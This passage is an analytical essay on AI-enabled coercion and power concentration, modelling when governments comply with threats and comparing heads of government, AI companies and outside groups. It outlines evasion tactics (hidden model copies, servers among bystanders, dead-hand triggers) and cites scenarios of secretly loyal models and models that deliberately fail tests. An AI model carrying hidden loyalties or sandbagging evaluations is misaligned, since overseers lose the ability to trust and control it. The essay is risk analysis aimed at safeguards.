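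Steckler's figures are strong evidence that a small group could not disarm the United States by hacking. They are weaker evidence about smaller countries, and about whether the military would know where to strike. Two million troops are of little use against a group nobody can find, and even a government that knows the group's location may hesitate to attack for fear of what would follow.

### Making retaliation fail

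A target government that is afraid to attack still has to compare attacking with the alternatives. Suppose it strongly believes the threat, so q_r is 0.9, while q_c is 0.1 and H is 100, as before. If the demand D is 20, the government expects to lose 30 by complying and 90 by refusing. Now suppose it could attack the group's weapon first, with a chance s of disabling it, but would suffer the full harm of 100 if the attack failed. It then expects to lose

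(1 − s) × 100

If we ignore the losses from the attack itself, attacking is better than complying when s is above 70 percent. If D is 60, the loss from complying is 70, and attacking is better when s is above 30 percent. So when a group demands power from a government that believes its threat, the government has a strong reason to attack first.

The group would try to make s small, for example by spreading copies of its AI. Shulman noted that copies are easy to store because hard disks are cheap. If the group hid ten copies and the government had an 80 percent chance of finding each one, there would still be an 89 percent chance that at least one survived. But a copy on a disk is harmless until it has chips to run on and some way to reach a weapon. Shulman thought developers could compress many of a large model's skills into smaller models that need fewer chips, although these could not do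 everything the original could.

If the group published its model, the model would be almost impossible to destroy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. But the group would lose control too, and its targets could download the same AI.

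A group could also protect its computers by housing them underground in concrete. The Emirates began considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A wealthy state can perhaps bear the expense and delay that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but a faction doing such a large excavation would attract attention long before the site was ready.

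A group might protect its computers better by placing them near bystanders than by fortifying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill many bystanders. A group making threats has the opposite incentive. It could keep its computers in a city, or in the same building as the servers of banks and hospitals, so that bombing them would hurt the public. This works against bombs but not against a cloud provider, which can close the group's account without cutting off other customers. To deter the provider, the group would have to threaten something worse than the loss of a building, such as the mass death in Shulman's scenario.

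A device like Dead Hand could carry out such a threat automatically if the group's servers stopped sending it a signal. The government would then have to find the device as well as the servers, which lowers s. But a power cut, a software fault or a provider suspending service over an unpaid bill could also stop the signal and trigger the device by mistake.

Finally, a group could shelter inside a state. Shulman suggested that a rogue AI could make its allies too dangerous to attack by rapidly improving their weapons, and a human group could offer a host government the same help in return for shelter. Foreign enemies would then have to risk war with the host to attack the group. Borders don't always deter attacks, though, and Iran was willing to hit American-owned computers in two neighbouring countries. The host might also decide to take over the machines. A group is safest if it is already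 the government, because it then controls the police and the army.

### The price of staying anonymous

Targets can't strike back at a group they can't identify. In the opening example, reducing the chance of retaliation from 100 percent to 10 percent lowered the compliance the group needed from 91 percent to 50 percent. Shulman expected an early AI takeover to begin in secret for much the same reason.

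However, anonymity makes a coercer's promises less believable. An anonymous coercer can break its word, discard its name and start over, whereas a known one may find that nobody trusts it again. The target also can't look up how an anonymous coercer treated previous victims, so q_c is harder to estimate and probably higher. A coercer could sign all its messages with the same cryptographic key, which would prove that they came from one source and let it build a record under a false name. But the target still couldn't rule out that the coercer would make its next demand under a different name.

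Continuing demands also give investigators more chances to find the group, because each message, payment or check on compliance may leave a trace. If each contact has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the group, a single ransom demand is fairly safe for the group, but weekly contact for a year carries a 41 percent chance of exposure. Moving money adds risk because somebody eventually has to spend it.

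Some demands reveal who is making them. A thief can collect a payment under a false name, but a faction that orders a president to resign in favour of its leader gives away its identity. It could make a less revealing demand, such as the release of many prisoners when it wants only one, or the repeal of a law that many companies dislike. It could influence policy this way for some time, but it could not openly take office or command the army without giving up the protection of anonymity.

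## How much depends on who threatens and on whose AI is stronger?

A head of government doesn't need to stay anonymous when threatening an official, because the police work for the head of government. The leaders of an AI company can't stay anonymous, and the police don't work for them. An outside group can hide, but it can only use AI that it can steal, buy or download.

| | Head of government's inner circle | Leaders of an AI company | Outside group |
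|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal | Courts, tax inspectors, police and armed forces | Very strong AI, and services that customers depend on, but few or no weapons | Stolen data, rented or downloaded AI, perhaps a few weapons |
| Legal cover | Can lawfully prosecute or dismiss people, unless courts or the legislature intervene | Can often lawfully refuse service, but can't threaten violence | None |
| Exposure to arrest or attack | Low at home while the police and army obey, though foreign states can retaliate | High, because their names, buildings and suppliers are known | Low while hidden, very high once found |
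| Ability to watch for obedience | State records, cameras and officials | Whatever customers tell the company's AI | Public acts, and whatever it can hack |

The head of government is in the strongest position in almost every respect except the AI itself, and may be able to buy the AI or order a company to supply it. The state's ordinary powers also make effective threats. For example, targets already know that tax audits exist, and the government can stop an audit when the target gives in.

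Even so, a ruler who relies on AI still relies on people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier about autocrats who use AI to monitor or replace their officials. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored objected, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019.

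Replacing officials makes the ruler dependent on the engineers who maintain the machines. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards of the Roman emperors. The engineers could delay an alert or change who gets flagged, and a ruler who doesn't understand their work might never notice. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government let tech workers defer conscription and later excused IT workers from mobilisation, rather than threatening them.

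Most autocracies also can't build the strongest AI themselves. Gunitsky gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. American companies would then run infrastructure that the Emirates' government depends on, and the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that Washington can cut off access.

### Threatening to stop service

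A company's leaders can punish customers by no longer serving them. *Merchants of Power* (Reed and Sage-Passant, 2026) describes a case involving Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In October 2026, Ukraine refused an American demand to stop striking Russian oil refineries. The Starlink terminals on Ukraine's drones then abruptly slowed.

Accounts differ over who was responsible. Musk said the US government paid for the terminals and set the terms of use. But Raw Story's *This Nobel Prize winner has a genius plan* (2026), a partisan article, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk personally ordered the slowdown and that President Trump then asked him to restore access. Depending on which account is right, either the government used a company to punish an ally or one executive did it without the government's approval.

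In either case, this kind of punishment has advantages over a drone strike. The target feels it immediately, and the company can reverse it when the target complies, so q_r (the chance of harm after refusal) can be high while q_c (the chance of harm after compliance) stays low. But the harm, H, depends on whether the target can find another supplier, and is small if the target can switch to an equally good AI model within a week.

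### Who is most likely to succeed?

Researchers disagree about which of these coercers is most dangerous. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing an overview of extreme power concentration, some people who fear a deliberate seizure of power worry mostly about the head of an AI company, and others about a head of state.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous November post linked to Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of both happening would put the risk at about 12 percent, plus any risk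 from futures where one or both assumptions fail.

The figures combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges are wide.

Most of the 23 percent comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. Routes with only a company leader total about 8 percent. nonplus rates them lower mainly because the company's government could notice the company's growing power and stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise considers a private company less likely to dominate the world than a government project or an international consortium, because the company's government starts with far more hard power and can monitor the company.

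This reasoning depends on the government noticing in time. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a chief executive who uses unmonitored AI assistants to get around the company's security and make its models secretly loyal, as in one of the coup scenarios. The government might learn little from the company itself. Davidson and colleagues noted that in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

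However, secrecy helps more with a surprise takeover than with a threat. A chief executive who wants to rule by threats has to make demands, and at that point the government may still control its police and soldiers. Kastner's executive would be safe only if those forces already relied on AI with hidden loyalties.

nonplus's estimates cover control gained by any means, so they don't show how much threats would contribute. They do suggest why a partnership between a government and a company is dangerous. The government would supply the police, the courts and the legal cover, and the company would supply the AI. Neither would then have much reason to stop the other. A commenter on an essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thought that governments were more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to be overpowered by them. This would put both sets of powers under one leader.

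### How a lead of months could grow

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might overcome its government's advantages. Cotra starts from the premise that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws as quickly as other AI can discover them. Armies may eventually need it to defend against other armies' AI.

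That is less worrying while several companies sell similar models, and Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader can make far more progress in those few months. Every other AI system might then be too weak to defend against the leader's, so if Anthropic led, as in Cotra's example, people might have to rely entirely on its model, Claude, for protection against Claude itself.

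A simple formula shows the effect:

capability gap = lead in time × speed of progress

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce at least as much progress as three years at the recent rate. At that speed, nine times the recent rate, a rival four months behind would be three years behind in capability, roughly the gap between GPT-2, an early language model, and ChatGPT. A rival two weeks behind would be about four months behind in capability.

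Cotra describes two ways the leading company could use such a gap. It could sell its AI to the police and the military, which would come to depend on it completely. If the AI secretly obeyed the chief executive, double agents would in effect run the whole government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

In the first case the company would hardly need to make a threat, since it would already control the forces that might stop it. Even without hidden loyalties, it could threaten to switch off the government's defences. This would be the same kind of leverage that Starlink has, on a much larger scale. The government would have no comparable supplier to turn to, so H would be enormous. But the company would also find it harder to promise restraint, because it could repeat the threat the next day.

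A lead can come from research, but Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that someone could also gain one instantly by hacking an AI system, giving it a particular loyalty, or seizing it through policy or force. Seizure is easiest for a head of government. Competition between companies therefore protects people better from the leaders of any one company than from a government with power over all the companies.

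### How close are the others?

In late 2026 the leading developers' models were still close in capability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in November, and trailed it by three points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were some months behind the best closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how many days they took to reach scores that the best closed models had already achieved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the delay from the length of tasks that models can complete. For many threats, hacking ability matters more than what either of these measured, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in hacking.

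| Open-weight AI | What the comparison measures | Delay behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall scores, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Overall scores, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Open-weight models generally | Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | About 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking and other cyber skills (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

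These figures are good evidence that no company had the kind of lead Cotra describes, at least in its public models. They are weaker evidence about models that companies keep to themselves. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic developed between January and March 2024 and released in June. If a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, a target using an open-weight model that trails the public frontier by 93 days is about six months behind the internal one.

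The figures also reflect the current speed of progress. If the leader began advancing nine times as fast, a 93-day delay would amount to about 2.3 years of progress at today's speed. Mowshowitz wrote in the same November post that AI capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year, so a small gap today is only limited reassurance.

People with equally capable models can also differ in how much AI they can run. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A town council and a cloud provider could run the same downloaded model, but the cloud provider could run far more copies.

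### What targets could do with comparable AI

Targets with AI about as good as the coercer's could weaken a threat by finding and fixing flaws in their own software before the coercer used them. They could also compare messages, payments and network records from many victims to find out who was behind the threats.

Repairs reduce k, the chance that the coercer's weapon exists and still works, and the risk of being traced reduces w, the chance that the coercer would use it. Suppose w is 0.8, k is 0.9, H is 100, q_c is 0.1 and D, the loss from meeting the demand, is 20. Then q_r, which is w × k, is 0.72, and the left side of the compliance condition is 62. This is more than D, so the target complies.

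| What the target's AI achieves | w | k | Left side of the condition | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 62 | Comply |
| Repairs halve k | 0.8 | 0.45 | 26 | Comply |
| Fear of being traced lowers w | 0.6 | 0.9 | 44 | Comply |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.45 | 17 | Refuse |

In this example, the two defences are enough only when combined. Tracing becomes more useful the longer a coercer keeps making demands. If AI raised the group's chance of being exposed by each weekly contact from 1 percent to 3 percent, its chance of being exposed within a year would rise from 41 percent to 79 percent.

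Exposing bluffs has a more mixed effect, because good checking stops people from paying hoaxers but makes real coercers easier to believe. Suppose 90 hoaxers send threats for every genuine coercer, as in the earlier example of easily made fakes. If the target's AI could identify 95 percent of the hoaxes without dismissing any real threats, a threat that passed the check would have an 18 percent chance of being genuine. If it could identify 99 percent, the chance would be 53 percent, and a target that had ignored every threat might start giving in to the ones that passed.

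Targets could also use AI to check whether a coercer kept its promises to earlier victims, which would help them estimate q_c. Page suggests a similar use in politics, where citizens could have AI agents compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with what they said in the past.

Finally, AI could help targets refuse together. Each target could privately tell a shared system, "I will refuse if at least 59 others do", and the system would announce the pledges only once 60 people had signed up. In the earlier example of a coercer who can punish only ten people, 60 is enough, because each refuser would expect to lose about 17, compared with 20 for complying. A coercer who announced whom they would punish first could still frighten those people into complying, unless the other refusers agreed to share the losses.

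All of this assumes that targets can trust their own AI. A system secretly loyal to the coercer could leave flaws unrepaired or pass on the list of pledges. Targets need AI from a supplier that the coercer doesn't control, but in Cotra's scenario there may be no such AI that is good enough.

Having comparable AI also helps a target much less when the coercer's power doesn't come from AI. AI might help a journalist threatened with prosecution find a legal defence, or show that prosecutors had spared the government's friends for the same conduct, but a court would still have to accept the argument. Whose AI is stronger therefore matters most when the threat depends on hacking or secrecy, and less when the person making it already commands the police.

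### Giving more people the strongest AI

To counter a company's lead, Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. Companies would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and adopt internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify compliance, because a company could otherwise hide its best model or, as Davidson and colleagues warn, instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests.

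Keeping several companies equally far ahead could also prevent one from dominating, but Cotra argues that a tight race would leave them less time to make sure they can control their own AI.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers, so that no one company could disable or misdirect the whole army. Legislatures and courts may also need strong AI to restrain leaders who have it. Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, who doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds will automatically work at AI speeds.

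One objection to wider access is that it also helps more people make threats. If a company sold its best model to 100,000 customers and one in 10,000 wanted to use it for extortion, the sale would equip ten extortionists. Safeguards in the model would stop some of them, but safeguards offer less protection once anyone can download and modify a model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it.

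This objection is more serious for some harms than for others. Defenders can repair a software flaw everywhere once they know about it, so giving them access to a model first, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview, can leave them safer. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind on hacking, defenders have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills. Biological weapons are much harder to defend against this way. The target's AI might quickly design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while others were dying. This is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous biological skills out of models on general sale, even if access to other skills widens.

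Someone then has to decide who gets the restricted models. Davidson and colleagues expect that a head of state could demand access on national security grounds, and could use the same argument to deny access to opposition parties, courts and journalists. Restrictions meant to disarm outside groups could therefore increase the advantage of the coercer that nonplus considers most likely to succeed. Giving the models to several independent institutions, but not to the public, would avoid part of this problem if the head of government couldn't choose the institutions alone.

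Cotra's rule would also not reduce an AI company's advantage in computing power. A company could sell a legislature access to its best model, with enough capacity to run a thousand copies, while running a million copies for itself. To close the gap, a rule would have to guarantee buyers a share of the chips as well as access to the model.
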